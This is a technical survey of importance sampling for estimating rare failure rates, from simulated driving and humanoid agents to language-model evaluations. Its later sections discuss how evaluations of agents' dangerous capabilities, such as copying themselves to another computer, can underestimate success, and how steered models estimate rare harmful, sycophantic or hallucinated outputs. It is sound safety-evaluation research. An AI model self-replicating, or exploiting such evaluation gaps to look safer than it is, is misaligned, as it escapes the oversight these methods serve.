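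$$E_q\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^2 f(x)\right]=\int\frac{p(x)^2f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx\;\geq\;\left(\int p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\,dx\right)^2$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the two sides are equal exactly when q is proportional to p√f.

If every case has some chance of failing, the middle expression equals μ both when q = pf/μ and when q = p, which is direct sampling. So a perfect failure predictor used without the square root would be no more precise than direct sampling.

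For example, suppose half of all starting poses lead to a fall once in 100 tries and the other half once in 10,000. Sampling in proportion to pf puts 100 runs into the first group for every one in the second. The second group then produces very few failures, each with a weight of about 50, which undoes the gain from sampling the first group more. Using the square root of f instead changes the ratio to 10 to 1 and cuts the number of runs needed by about 40%. If each case either always fails or never does, f is 0 or 1 and the square root changes nothing.

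To sample from this proposal, the evaluator draws a starting condition from p, accepts it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws again. Each rejected condition requires only a network prediction. Each failure gets a weight of Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over many draws from p.

### The driving and humanoid results

The driving agent raced on randomly generated tracks in the simulator TORCS, and any collision with a wall was a failure. Twelve numbers described each track. The humanoid, a simulated body with 21 joints, started from a random standing pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 meters. Uesato and colleagues compared the predictor with direct sampling on two tasks, finding one failure and estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability:

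| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, direct sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| One failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate, direct sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the search for one failure, the evaluator looked at 1,000 or 10,000 candidate starting conditions and ran the one with the highest predicted risk. With the time to train the predictor included, the search was 27 times faster than direct sampling for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

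The saving is much smaller for estimating the failure rate, about 14-fold and 34-fold, because one especially risky pose is enough to find a failure, while estimating the rate requires sampling every kind of failure.

A simpler baseline reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. On the humanoid task, it needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one agent it found no failures. On the driving task, fewer than 20 of those starting conditions were tracks that p could generate, and none led to a crash.

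To check the estimates, Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. They take the accuracy of the predictor's estimates as evidence of good coverage, since badly undersampling some kind of failure would have made the estimates scatter. But accuracy within a factor of three is a loose standard, which an estimator that always missed half the failures would meet. They also report that the predictor has a clear advantage over direct sampling under tighter and looser standards.

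The method also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Direct sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The agent chosen using the predictor-based estimates failed less than a third as often as the one direct sampling would have picked. Choosing the last version by default would have been a poor rule, because it wasn't the most reliable.

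Later work still sampled toward predicted failures but changed what the evaluator controls. Uesato and colleagues chose only the starting condition, but many systems fail because of a series of small disturbances along the way, such as gusts or sensor errors. A proposal distribution for those disturbances has to cover far more variables.

### Proposals for many inputs

A Gaussian mixture becomes hard to fit as the number of inputs grows. With 200 inputs, describing the spread of one Gaussian takes 20,100 numbers, because every pair of inputs can vary together. A mixture of eight Gaussians needs about 160,000. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) used about 2,000 cases to estimate these numbers at each stage of the cross-entropy method.

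Kruse and colleagues use low-rank mixtures instead. Each cloud can stretch freely in a few directions (eight in their experiments) and has the same width in all the others. With 200 inputs, describing each cloud takes about 1,600 numbers. They tried both kinds of mixture on a mathematical test function with four failure regions, a vibrating mechanical system with two, and a simulated F-16 whose ground-collision avoidance system receives faulty sensor readings. Failure rates were between 6 and 10 in 10,000.

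On the first two systems, with 40 to 200 inputs, the low-rank cross-entropy estimates were within 2.4% of the reference rate on average. The full mixtures underestimated that rate by more than 99%. The low-rank fits used 30,000 runs, and direct sampling with the same number would have had a typical error of about 19%.

The F-16 results were much worse. Even the better low-rank method's estimates were 49% too low on average, after about 69,000 runs. Direct sampling, which needs no proposal, would have done better on this problem. At that failure rate, 69,000 direct runs would produce about 42 failures and give a typical error of 15%.

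Delecki and colleagues handle long sequences differently. Their proposal is a neural network that takes the system's current state and returns a normal distribution for the next disturbance only. The weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$w=\frac{d(x_1\mid s_1)}{q(x_1\mid s_1)}\times\frac{d(x_2\mid s_2)}{q(x_2\mid s_2)}\times\cdots$$

Here d is the real distribution of the disturbance x in state s, and q is the network's distribution for it. The system's own dynamics are the same under both distributions, so they cancel. The number of outputs the network must learn then depends on the size of one disturbance, not on the length of the run.

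They tested four systems with failure rates of 2 to 7 in 100,000, using 50,000 runs per estimate. The average error was between 2% and 6%. Their hardest case, another F-16 simulation, had six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 in all. Its estimates varied by about 10% from one trial to the next, and direct sampling would need about 1.5 million runs for that precision. This doesn't show that the method is better than low-rank mixtures, because the two F-16 simulations differ in their starting positions, disturbances and failure rates.

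These three Stanford studies, by Corso, Delecki, Kruse and their colleagues, each use one simulator both to fit the proposal and to estimate the failure rate, so they show how well a proposal can describe that simulator's failures but not how well it carries over to a more realistic one.

Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, do change models. They skip the fitting and let the cheap model define the proposal:

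$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{-\ell\tanh h(x)}}{Z}$$

The function h is the cheap model's margin of safety, which is negative when the cheap model fails. The constant ℓ sets how strongly the proposal favors cases where the cheap model fails, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no weight can exceed Ze<sup>ℓ</sup>, even if the costly model fails in a case where the cheap model has a very large margin of safety.

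A Langevin algorithm, which is a kind of random walk, samples cases from this formula. Each step moves the current case slightly in the direction that raises q and adds noise. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the move so that, in the long run, the walk visits cases in the proportions the formula gives. The direction comes from the cheap model's gradient, so that gradient must be computable, as it is for neural networks and many simplified physical formulas. Cheng and Doostan evaluate the cheap model about a million times for each problem.

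With the best setting of ℓ, the typical error was 0.3% on a water-flow formula with eight inputs. Poor settings raised it to 5–8%. On a synthetic problem with 1,000 inputs, the error was about 20%, compared with 64% for the cheap model's own failure rate, and the method beat direct sampling only when the budget was about 300 costly runs or fewer. The estimates also had a bias of about 2%, which Cheng and Doostan attribute to the random walk not reproducing q exactly. Most of the failure rates they tested were between 1% and 5%, where direct sampling is still practical, so the experiments provide little evidence about very rare failures.

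| Proposal | Number of inputs | Separate failure regions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture, cross-entropy (Kruse and colleagues) | 40 to 202 | 2 or 4 | Over 99% too low on average |
| Low-rank mixture, cross-entropy (Kruse and colleagues) | 40 to 200 | 2 or 4 | Up to 2.4% on average |
| The same, on the F-16 | 202 | 2 | 49% too low on average |
| State-dependent (Delecki and colleagues) | 20 to 1,200 | 2 in at least two of the four systems | 2% to 6% on average |
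| Langevin (Cheng and Doostan) | 4 to 1,000 | 2, in a one-input demonstration | Typically 0.3% with 8 inputs, 20% with 1,000 |

For a handful of inputs, a plain mixture is the simplest choice, but the evaluator has to guess how many clouds to use. Cheng and Doostan compared their method with mixtures of 1, 3, 5 and 10 clouds and kept the best mixture, which an evaluator can't do without knowing the true failure rate. For long sequences of disturbances, the state-dependent proposals have the best results so far.

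### Collapse onto a few failure regions

The usual fault in a fitted proposal is that it misses some failure regions. Corso and colleagues saw this with a pendulum that a controller tries to balance against random pushes, and that can fall to the left or the right. With a single state-dependent proposal and continuously varying pushes, their estimates were 51% too low on average, because the proposal tended to learn only one direction.

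The estimates from ten trials were half the true value, but their standard deviation was only 2 percentage points. An evaluator who checked the procedure by repeating it would not have noticed the error.

In theory, the cross-entropy objective should prevent this, because the divergence from q\* becomes very large if the proposal gives almost no probability to a region where failures occur. But the evaluator estimates that divergence from samples of the current proposal. A region that produces no samples adds nothing to the sum, so the estimate doesn't penalize the next proposal for missing it. A small imbalance in an early batch can therefore grow until one region has all the samples.

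A single bell curve can also widen to cover both regions and the safe cases between them. Samples from it then include fewer failures, many with small weights. Corso and colleagues suggest both explanations for the low estimates from their version of the cross-entropy method.

Collapse can be hard to see in summary statistics. On the F-16, the full mixtures produced only stalls, while the low-rank ones produced both stalls and ground collisions. Yet the full mixtures scored better on a standard measure of coverage, which Kruse and colleagues had computed on the sensor disturbances rather than on what happened to the aircraft. They noticed the collapse when they plotted the flights.

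### Remedies for collapse

One remedy is to flatten the proposal so that it favors predicted failures less strongly. Uesato and colleagues replace √f with f<sup>α</sup> and choose an α below ½ if they suspect that the predictor underestimates some risks. Suppose the predictor rates a dangerous pose 10,000 times too low. With α = ½, the proposal samples that pose 100 times less often than it should, relative to other poses. With α = ¼, the shortfall is only a factor of 10. Their humanoid predictor also gave higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data, which helped guard against underestimating their risk.

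A defensive mixture, which mixes some of the reference distribution p back into the proposal, also flattens the proposal. It didn't improve the pendulum estimates. Corso and colleagues suggest this was because sampling from p never produced a failure, so that share of the runs added nothing. Defensive mixtures limit how much a huge weight can distort the estimate, but they don't make it possible to find a one-in-50,000 failure with a few thousand runs.

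A second remedy is to fit several proposals from different starting points. Corso and colleagues trained two proposals together, assigned each sampled run to the proposal that made it more probable, and updated each proposal only on its own runs. After training, one proposal pushed the pendulum left and the other pushed it right, and the average error shrank from −51% to −4%. But when pushes were limited to a few fixed sizes, adding a second proposal made the ordinary cross-entropy estimates worse, from 51% too low to 62% too low.

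Cheng and Doostan recommend running several Langevin walks from different starting points. In their one-input demonstration, 100 walks found both failure regions, but the task was easy because every walk started at the midpoint between them. If walks rarely cross between regions, the share of samples in each region depends on where the walks began, yet the weights are calculated as if those shares matched q. With a fitted mixture, the evaluator at least knows the exact probability of every sample.

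A third remedy is to use a broader definition of failure while fitting the proposal and the strict definition when computing the final estimate. Delecki and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail result with a smooth score that gives near misses partial credit, which lets their sampler move gradually from safe runs toward failures. On the same pendulum, their estimates were 4% too low on average, compared with 54% for the cross-entropy method.

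With two models, lowering the threshold on the cheap one can broaden the definition of failure. In Cheng and Doostan's 1,000-input problem, both outputs depend on a single number u. The costly output is e<sup>u</sup>, and it exceeds the failure threshold of 20 when u is above 3.00. The cheap output is 1 + u + u²/2, which grows more slowly. A threshold of 20 on the cheap output would have flagged only cases with u above 5.24 and missed nearly every real failure. Cheng and Doostan used 8 instead, which flags cases with u above 2.87, including all the real failures and some near misses.

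A broad definition lowers the share of costly runs that end in failure. If the cheap test flags ten times as many cases as really fail, and misses none, sampling evenly from the flagged cases gives one failure in ten costly runs, so finding a hundred failures would take about 1,000 runs. Too narrow a definition can be worse. If it leads the proposal to miss a region holding half the failures, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and another 1,000 runs from the same proposal probably won't change that.

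## Running the costly test and reweighting its results

Once the proposal is ready, the evaluator runs the costly test on cases drawn from it, adds up the weights of the failures and divides the total by the number of runs.

Suppose a car meets three types of case: ordinary driving (A), rain by day (B) and rain at night (C).

| | A | B | C | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real use, p | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 | |
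| Failure rate in the cheap test | 0 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 5.8 in 10,000 |
| Failure rate in the costly test | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| Share of costly runs, q | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.33 | |
| Weight, p/q | 49.5 | 0.0138 | 0.0030 | |

The evaluator knows p and the failure rates on the cheap test, but not those on the costly test. The square-root rule, applied to the cheap test's rates, gives B about twice as many runs as C and gives A none. The evaluator reserves 2% of the runs for A in case the cheap test missed failures there. The cheap test's rates for B and C are both double the costly test's rates, which doesn't affect the split between them.

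In 1,000 costly runs, the evaluator would expect about 6.5 failures of type B and 66 of type C. Suppose the actual counts are 7 and 64. The raw failure rate is 7.1%, and the weighted estimate is (7 × 0.0138 + 64 × 0.0030)/1,000, or about 2.9 in 10,000. The cheap test alone would have given 5.8 in 10,000.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

Write r(x) for the costly test's failure rate on cases of type x. A run drawn from q adds p(x)/q(x) to the total if it fails and nothing if it passes, so on average it adds

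$$\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,r(x)=\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0}p(x)\,r(x)$$

The right-hand side is the failure rate μ if q is positive wherever p times r is. The average of N runs has the same mean. The cheap test affected only the choice of q, and q cancels, so the cheap test's errors can't bias the result. Owen (2018) gives the same proof for continuous inputs in *Monte Carlo*.

If q leaves out a type of case that sometimes fails, the sum loses that term, so the estimate is too low on average. Leaving out a type that never fails doesn't bias the estimate, but the evaluator rarely knows which types those are. Chaudhuri and Willcox therefore require q to cover every case that p can produce.

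The proof assumes that the evaluator chose q before seeing the costly results. If the evaluator adjusts q to fit those results and then reuses the same runs, the weights depend on the outcomes and the cancellation fails. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, warns that choosing a proposal this way causes some bias. If the family of proposals is very flexible, the one that looks best puts all its probability on the cases already observed. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing fresh outputs from the finished proposal for the final estimate.

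The proof also assumes that p is correct. If rainy nights really made up 2 cases in 1,000 instead of 1, the estimate would include only half of their contribution to the failure rate, however many runs the evaluator did.

### Scarce failures and uneven weights

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the weighted estimate into two parts. Write ρ for the share of runs from q that fail:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}+\frac{\chi^2}{\rho}\right]$$

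The first term is large if failures are scarce even under the proposal, and the second is large if the failures have very uneven weights. The quantity χ² compares the mix of failures in real use with the mix in the test. If type k makes up a share a<sub>k</sub> of the failures under p and b<sub>k</sub> under q, then χ² is the sum of (a<sub>k</sub> − b<sub>k</sub>)²/b<sub>k</sub>. If the two mixes are the same, every failure has the same weight and χ² is zero.

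In the example, 7.25% of costly runs fail, so the first term is 0.9275/0.0725, or 12.8. Type B supplies 31% of the failures in real use but only 9% of those in the test, which makes χ² about 0.60 and the second term 8.2. The two terms add up to 21.0, so with 1,000 runs the relative error is the square root of 21.0/1,000, or 14.5%.

Under direct sampling, every weight is 1, so the second term is zero, but the first term is about 3,447. The proposal therefore cuts the variance per run by a factor of about 164 (3,447 / 21.0). Direct sampling would need about 164,000 runs to match the precision of these 1,000.

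Making the weights equal isn't always worthwhile, because it can mean fewer failures. The evaluator could give B nine times as many runs as C, as in real use, while keeping 2% for A. Every failure would then have the same weight, but only 2.8% of runs would fail and the bracket would rise from 21.0 to 34.2, so somewhat uneven weights are better here.

Weights can also become uneven when the proposal changes things that have little to do with the failure. Owen's example is a software project with ten tasks of random length, where failure means taking more than 70 days. The first proposal made every task four times longer on average. In 10,000 runs, a single run had 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would carry as much information, was only 4.9. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where a delay holds up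 the whole project. With 200,000 runs, this gave an estimated failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 1.1%. The variance was about 1,200 times lower than with direct sampling.

### Failures that the cheap test never showed

Now suppose ordinary driving (type A) fails in the costly test at a rate of 2 in 10,000, perhaps because low sun blinds a camera that the cheap simulator doesn't model, and everything else stays the same. Because ordinary driving is so common, the overall failure rate rises from 2.9 to 4.88 in 10,000, and type A now accounts for about 41% of all failures.

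The evaluator runs the same 1,000 tests. About 20 are of type A, and each of those has a 2-in-10,000 chance of failing, so 99.6% of such experiments produce no type A failure. In those experiments, the estimate centers on 2.9 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 0.42 in 10,000. The usual 95% interval would run from about 2.1 to 3.7 in 10,000, well below the true rate of 4.88 in 10,000.

In the other 0.4% of experiments, an A failure appears. It has a weight of 49.5 and adds about 0.05 to the estimate, which makes the result around 100 times too high. These rare overestimates are just large enough to raise the average over all experiments to 4.88 in 10,000.

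In the variance formula, the scarcity term is still 12.8, but the term for uneven weights has risen from 8.2 to about 41,000. The proposal that was 164 times better than direct sampling is now 20 times worse. An evaluator who saw no A failures and estimated the variance from the data would still get the old, reassuring figure. Yang and colleagues make the same point about language models, that an evaluator can't be sure from the observed weights that a proposal covers failures nobody has observed.

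If the evaluator had set q(A) to zero, the estimate would converge to 2.9 in 10,000, which is 41% too low, and more runs would only narrow the interval around that figure. Giving A 2% of the runs makes the estimate unbiased, but this usually makes no visible difference in a single experiment of 1,000 runs, because finding failures this rare takes far more runs on ordinary cases.

### Defensive mixtures

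Hesterberg introduced defensive mixtures to keep weights from becoming huge. A share λ of the runs comes from p and the rest from q:

$$q_\lambda(x)=\lambda\,p(x)+(1-\lambda)\,q(x)$$

Since q<sub>λ</sub> is never less than λp, no weight can exceed 1/λ. The mean square of a run's weighted result equals the average under p of the weight times the failure indicator, so it is at most μ/λ, compared with μ under direct sampling. For rare failures, the variance of a defensive mixture is therefore at most about 1/λ times that of direct sampling, however bad q is.

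Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. A larger λ suits problems where the proposal is likely to be poor, and a smaller one suits the accurate estimation of a small probability. Applied to the example, with the original q as the other component, the choices compare as follows:

| λ | Runs on type A | Weight of an A failure | Variance compared with direct sampling, if A never fails | The same, if A fails 2 times in 10,000 | Chance of seeing no A failure in 1,000 runs |
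|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 49.5 | 164 times lower | 20 times higher | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 11.7% | 8.5 | 147 times lower | 3.4 times higher | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 2.0 | 81 times lower | 1.2 times lower | 90.4% |
| 1 (direct sampling) | 99% | 1 | equal | equal | 82.0% |

Setting λ to 0.1 reduces the gain only from 164 to 147 if the cheap test was right about A, and makes the loss much smaller if it was wrong. With half the runs on A, the evaluator avoids doing worse than direct sampling, but the gain is only about 1.2 times if A does fail.

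Even direct sampling would miss the A failures in 82% of experiments, so the mixture helps mainly by reducing the error when an experiment does find one. At λ = 0.5, an A failure adds about 0.002 to the estimate, which is four times the true rate rather than 100 times.

Dividing the runs differently among these three types would not help much. Once A fails at this rate, even the best q, which gives A about 91% of the runs, only halves the variance of direct sampling. The original 164-fold gain depended on ordinary driving being safe. To gain much more, the evaluator would have to split ordinary driving into narrower types and find out which contain the failures, for example by testing drives into low sun separately.

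Owen points out that a defensive mixture can also lose much of the advantage of an excellent proposal q, since the guarantee compares the mixture with direct sampling, not with q alone.

Taking exactly λN runs from p and the rest from q gives less random error than choosing the source of each run at random. Every run should have the weight p/q<sub>λ</sub>, whichever component it came from. If the runs from p were given a weight of 1, the estimate would still be unbiased but would have more variance. In the example, a single C failure among those runs would add 0.001 to the estimate, more than three times the original failure rate. With the mixture weight at λ = 0.1, the same failure adds about 0.000003.

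Hesterberg developed the method for an electric utility that had to decide how much oil to store for the winter. The utility burned oil only when its other sources fell short. In a simplified version of its model, the oil ran out in about 3 winters in 1,000. A shortage could result from one very bad month or from two or three moderately bad ones.

A proposal that simply makes every month worse produces plenty of shortages, but it undersamples those caused by a single month, and their weights have no upper limit. Hesterberg warns that this can be impossible to diagnose from the observed weights, because the undersampled part of the shortage region may contain no runs, which is the same problem as with type A.

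Hesterberg tried two defensive mixtures, both with λ = 0.5 and 500 runs per estimate. The simpler one used a single proposal that made all three months worse, and it reduced the variance of the estimated shortage probability by a factor of 12 compared with direct sampling. The other used a separate component for each of the seven possible combinations of bad months, and it reduced the variance by a factor of 55 compared with direct sampling. Much of the extra gain came from knowing in advance how shortages can arise.

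### Self-normalized weights

So far the evaluator has divided the weighted failures by the number of runs. Another option is to divide by the sum of all the weights, including those of the runs that passed. With w<sub>i</sub> for the weight of run i, and Y<sub>i</sub> equal to 1 if it failed and 0 if it passed, the self-normalized estimate is

$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so this works even if the evaluator knows p or q only up to a constant. That can happen when a formula gives the relative probabilities of cases but adding them up to get the normalizing constant is too hard, as with Z in the Langevin method of Cheng and Doostan.

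The proposal must now be positive wherever p is, even where nothing fails, because passing runs count toward the denominator. The estimate is also slightly biased, though the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For rare failures, the increase in variance usually matters more than this bias.

In the original example, where A never fails, the 20 or so A runs make up about 99% of the total weight. If by chance only 15 of the 1,000 runs are of type A, the sum of the weights falls by about a quarter and the estimated failure rate rises by about a third, even though nothing the evaluator learned about failures justifies the change. For large samples, self-normalizing multiplies the variance by about 3.4 and reduces the gain over direct sampling from 164 to about 49. Fixing the number of runs of each type in advance would remove this error.

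Self-normalized estimates also can't have a variance approaching zero, as plain weights can, and Owen shows that the best proposal for them produces failures only half the time. For a rare failure, the formula gives a relative error of at least about 2/√N after N runs, so an error of 1% takes at least 40,000 runs even with the best proposal.

Hesterberg compared the plain and self-normalized estimates of the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, which is 1%. Each estimate used 40 runs, and Hesterberg repeated the experiment 2,000 times. With a proposal centered on the threshold and no defensive mixture, the self-normalized estimate had a mean squared error about 60 times that of the plain one and higher than that of direct sampling. A defensive mixture reduced the ratio between the two estimates' errors to about three at λ = 0.1 and nearly one at λ = 0.5. Hesterberg recommends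 the plain estimate for small probabilities.

The plain estimate is inaccurate for common outcomes, though. If the evaluator in the car example used it to estimate the share of drives that pass, the typical error would be about 22 percentage points, because the result would depend almost entirely on how many A cases happened to come up. Estimating the failure rate and subtracting it from 1 is far more accurate.

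### Biased estimates of what agents can do

Evaluators of language-model agents have used similar estimates that don't meet the conditions for being unbiased. The rare event in this work is an agent succeeding at a dangerous task, such as copying itself to another computer. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating success rates too low to measure by running the whole task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) and found that they underestimate agents' capabilities.

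The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at each step as if it had already finished the earlier ones, measures how often it completes that step, and multiplies the rates together. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent completes each one once in 20 tries. Then 1 full run in 400 would succeed, and only about five of 100 full runs would reach the second step. Testing each step 100 times estimates the success rate of full runs with roughly a tenth of the variance that 100 full runs would give.

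The calculation resembles subset simulation, and it is correct if every success passes through all the milestones in order. But agents often find other routes, such as doing the steps in a different order or solving the problem in a way the evaluator didn't foresee. Those successes get no probability, just as ordinary driving would with q(A) = 0, so the estimate is too low.

The expert best-of-N method is for tasks where the agent can't get past a milestone. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i, the evaluator multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The multiplier shrinks because, by an argument from information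 theory, an expert who has to look further down the list is giving the model more help.

Højmark and colleagues treat this as importance sampling with the wrong weights. The expert's choices change the distribution of the agent's actions, so the correct factor would be p/q. If almost any continuation would make progress, the expert has hardly changed anything and the factor should be close to 1, but the method never uses a factor above 1/2.

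To measure the bias, they used ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, with two to eight milestones each. GPT-4o attempted six of them and GPT-3.5 the other four. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times, starting the later ones from successful attempts at the one before. For the expert method, they made three runs per task with 16 continuations at each step. These are the results for six of the tasks, with success in the full runs judged by the final answer alone:

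| Task | Success rate in full runs | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Write and use a Collatz script | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate freon volumes | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

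The milestone estimate was below the measured success rate on all ten tasks, and on seven the measured rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval. When Højmark and colleagues counted a full run as a success only if the agent also submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the measured rate was outside the interval on just one task. This suggests that most of the bias came from successes that the milestones excluded, not from the multiplication.

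The expert estimates were much worse. They were about 4 to 450 times too low, except on one task where the estimate rounded to zero and the measured success rate was 25%. They also showed little relation to which tasks the agents found easy. The reason is clear from the doubling task, which has eight trivial steps. Eight factors of 1/2 give 1/256, or 0.4%, the estimate in the table. Højmark and colleagues had also left out failed expert runs, and leaving them out should have raised the estimates.

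These experiments measure the bias on tasks that agents completed between 3% and 96% of the time, because the true rate had to be measurable by direct sampling. They don't show how large the bias would be for a task that succeeds once in a million attempts. But the causes of the bias remain when success is rare, and a task with more steps gives the agent more chances to leave the expected route.

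Underestimates are the dangerous error here because they make a model look safer than it is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a published result from Phuong and colleagues. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. The reported upper bound on the success rate was below 1 in 2,700, whereas forty full runs without a success would give a 95% upper bound of about 7%. The much lower bound depends on assuming that an agent has to pass through those four milestones to complete the task and that the prepared starting points resemble the situations it would reach by itself.

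A different conversion formula can't fix the expert method. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. The success rate barely changes, but each added step multiplies the score by 1/2 or less. With enough added steps, the easy task gets the same score as a hard one, so no formula could turn that score into the right success rate for both.

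A better factor would be the share of continuations that make progress. If 12 of the 16 make progress, the factor is 12/16, and the evaluator continues from one of those 12 at random. Multiplying the shares from each step gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent succeeds through steps the expert would accept. The estimate still leaves out successes that include a step the expert would have rejected, and the expert has to judge all 16 continuations at every step instead of stopping at the first good one.

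## Estimating rare outputs of language models with less safe versions of the model

In the expert best-of-N method, a human changes what the agent does, and nobody can calculate the correct weight. If a second language model writes the outputs instead, the evaluator can calculate the weight exactly, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. The second model is usually a version of the model under test (the target model) altered to refuse less often or misbehave more.

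The altered model takes the place of the cheap test, but the test environment stays the same. The altered model answers the same requests as the original, the same judge grades its answers, and each answer takes about as much compute to produce. Yang and colleagues found that each output took about 10% more compute than with direct sampling on GPT-2 Small. The method saves compute because failures are common in the altered model, so it needs far fewer outputs.

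The reference distribution p is now the target model's distribution over answers to one fixed request x, and the proposal q is the altered model's. An answer y of T tokens has the weight

$$w(y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the target model starts its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 times, the altered model does so half the time, and both models give every later token the same probability. Each harmful answer that starts with "Sure" then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 200 of 1,000 answers sampled from the altered model are harmful and all 200 start with "Sure", the estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.002/1,000, or 4 in 10,000.

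The calculation requires token probabilities from both models, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its replies can't do it.

### Early work on rare inputs

The first experiments of this kind on language models varied the inputs and kept the model fixed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's most probable next token. The models always output the most probable token, so only the input was random.

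The chosen tokens came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton measured these rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One raised the probability of input tokens that made the model more likely to output the target token, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that together had this effect. The first method worked better on the smaller models, and the second worked better on the larger ones.

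Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require finding a failing input. Their main version split the final activations into two uncorrelated parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and recombined them across samples, turning n real samples into n² synthetic ones. This method was more accurate than direct sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center, where the work was done, gives a case where importance sampling would fail. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy.

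Single tokens are an artificial target, since a developer could block a dangerous one with a filter. ARC notes that the worrying failures probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. Later methods therefore hold the request fixed and look for rare answers.

### A steered model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues make their proposal by steering the target model, which means shifting its internal activations while it writes to make the unwanted behavior more common. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but more of them are answers the target model would hardly ever give, so the weights become uneven. Two other settings bring the proposal closer to the target model.

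The first is mixing, in which the proposal averages the steered model's probabilities with the target model's at each token. This resembles a defensive mixture but gives a much weaker guarantee. An equal mix limits the ratio p/q to 2 for a single token, but over 20 tokens the ratios could multiply to about a million. A defensive mixture would choose one of the two models at random for each whole answer, which would limit the answer's weight to 2.

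In the second setting, the steered model writes the first few tokens, then the target model writes the rest. After the switch, p and q are the same, so later tokens don't change the weight. This suits failures that depend on the opening, such as starting to help with a harmful request instead of refusing it.

Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point with a version of the cross-entropy method. They generate answers under many random combinations of settings, keep the harmful ones, and weight each by its probability under the target model. They then pick the combination that gives these answers the highest weighted average log probability. They can score a new combination without generating more answers, because the models only have to compute the probabilities of the existing ones.

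They tuned the settings on 10% of their 313 harmful requests and used the same settings for all of them. This keeps tuning practical, but a steering strength that suits one request may be too weak or too strong for another. Tuning also requires examples of harmful answers, and Yang and colleagues point out that these may be hard to obtain if the failure is very rare.

With 1,000 answers per request, the weighted estimates generally agreed with reference values from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than direct sampling. They found similar results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. The advantage over direct sampling was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

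Ten thousand samples are too few to check the lowest estimates. A single failure gives a reference value of one in 10,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out every request with no failures in the reference sample, which for Olmo-3-7B would remove about 82% of the requests.

Dropping the zeros also distorts the comparison for the rarest failures that remain. If a request's true failure rate is one in 100,000, about one reference sample in ten will contain a failure. The reference value from such a sample will be at least ten times too high, so a correct weighted estimate will look at least ten times too low.

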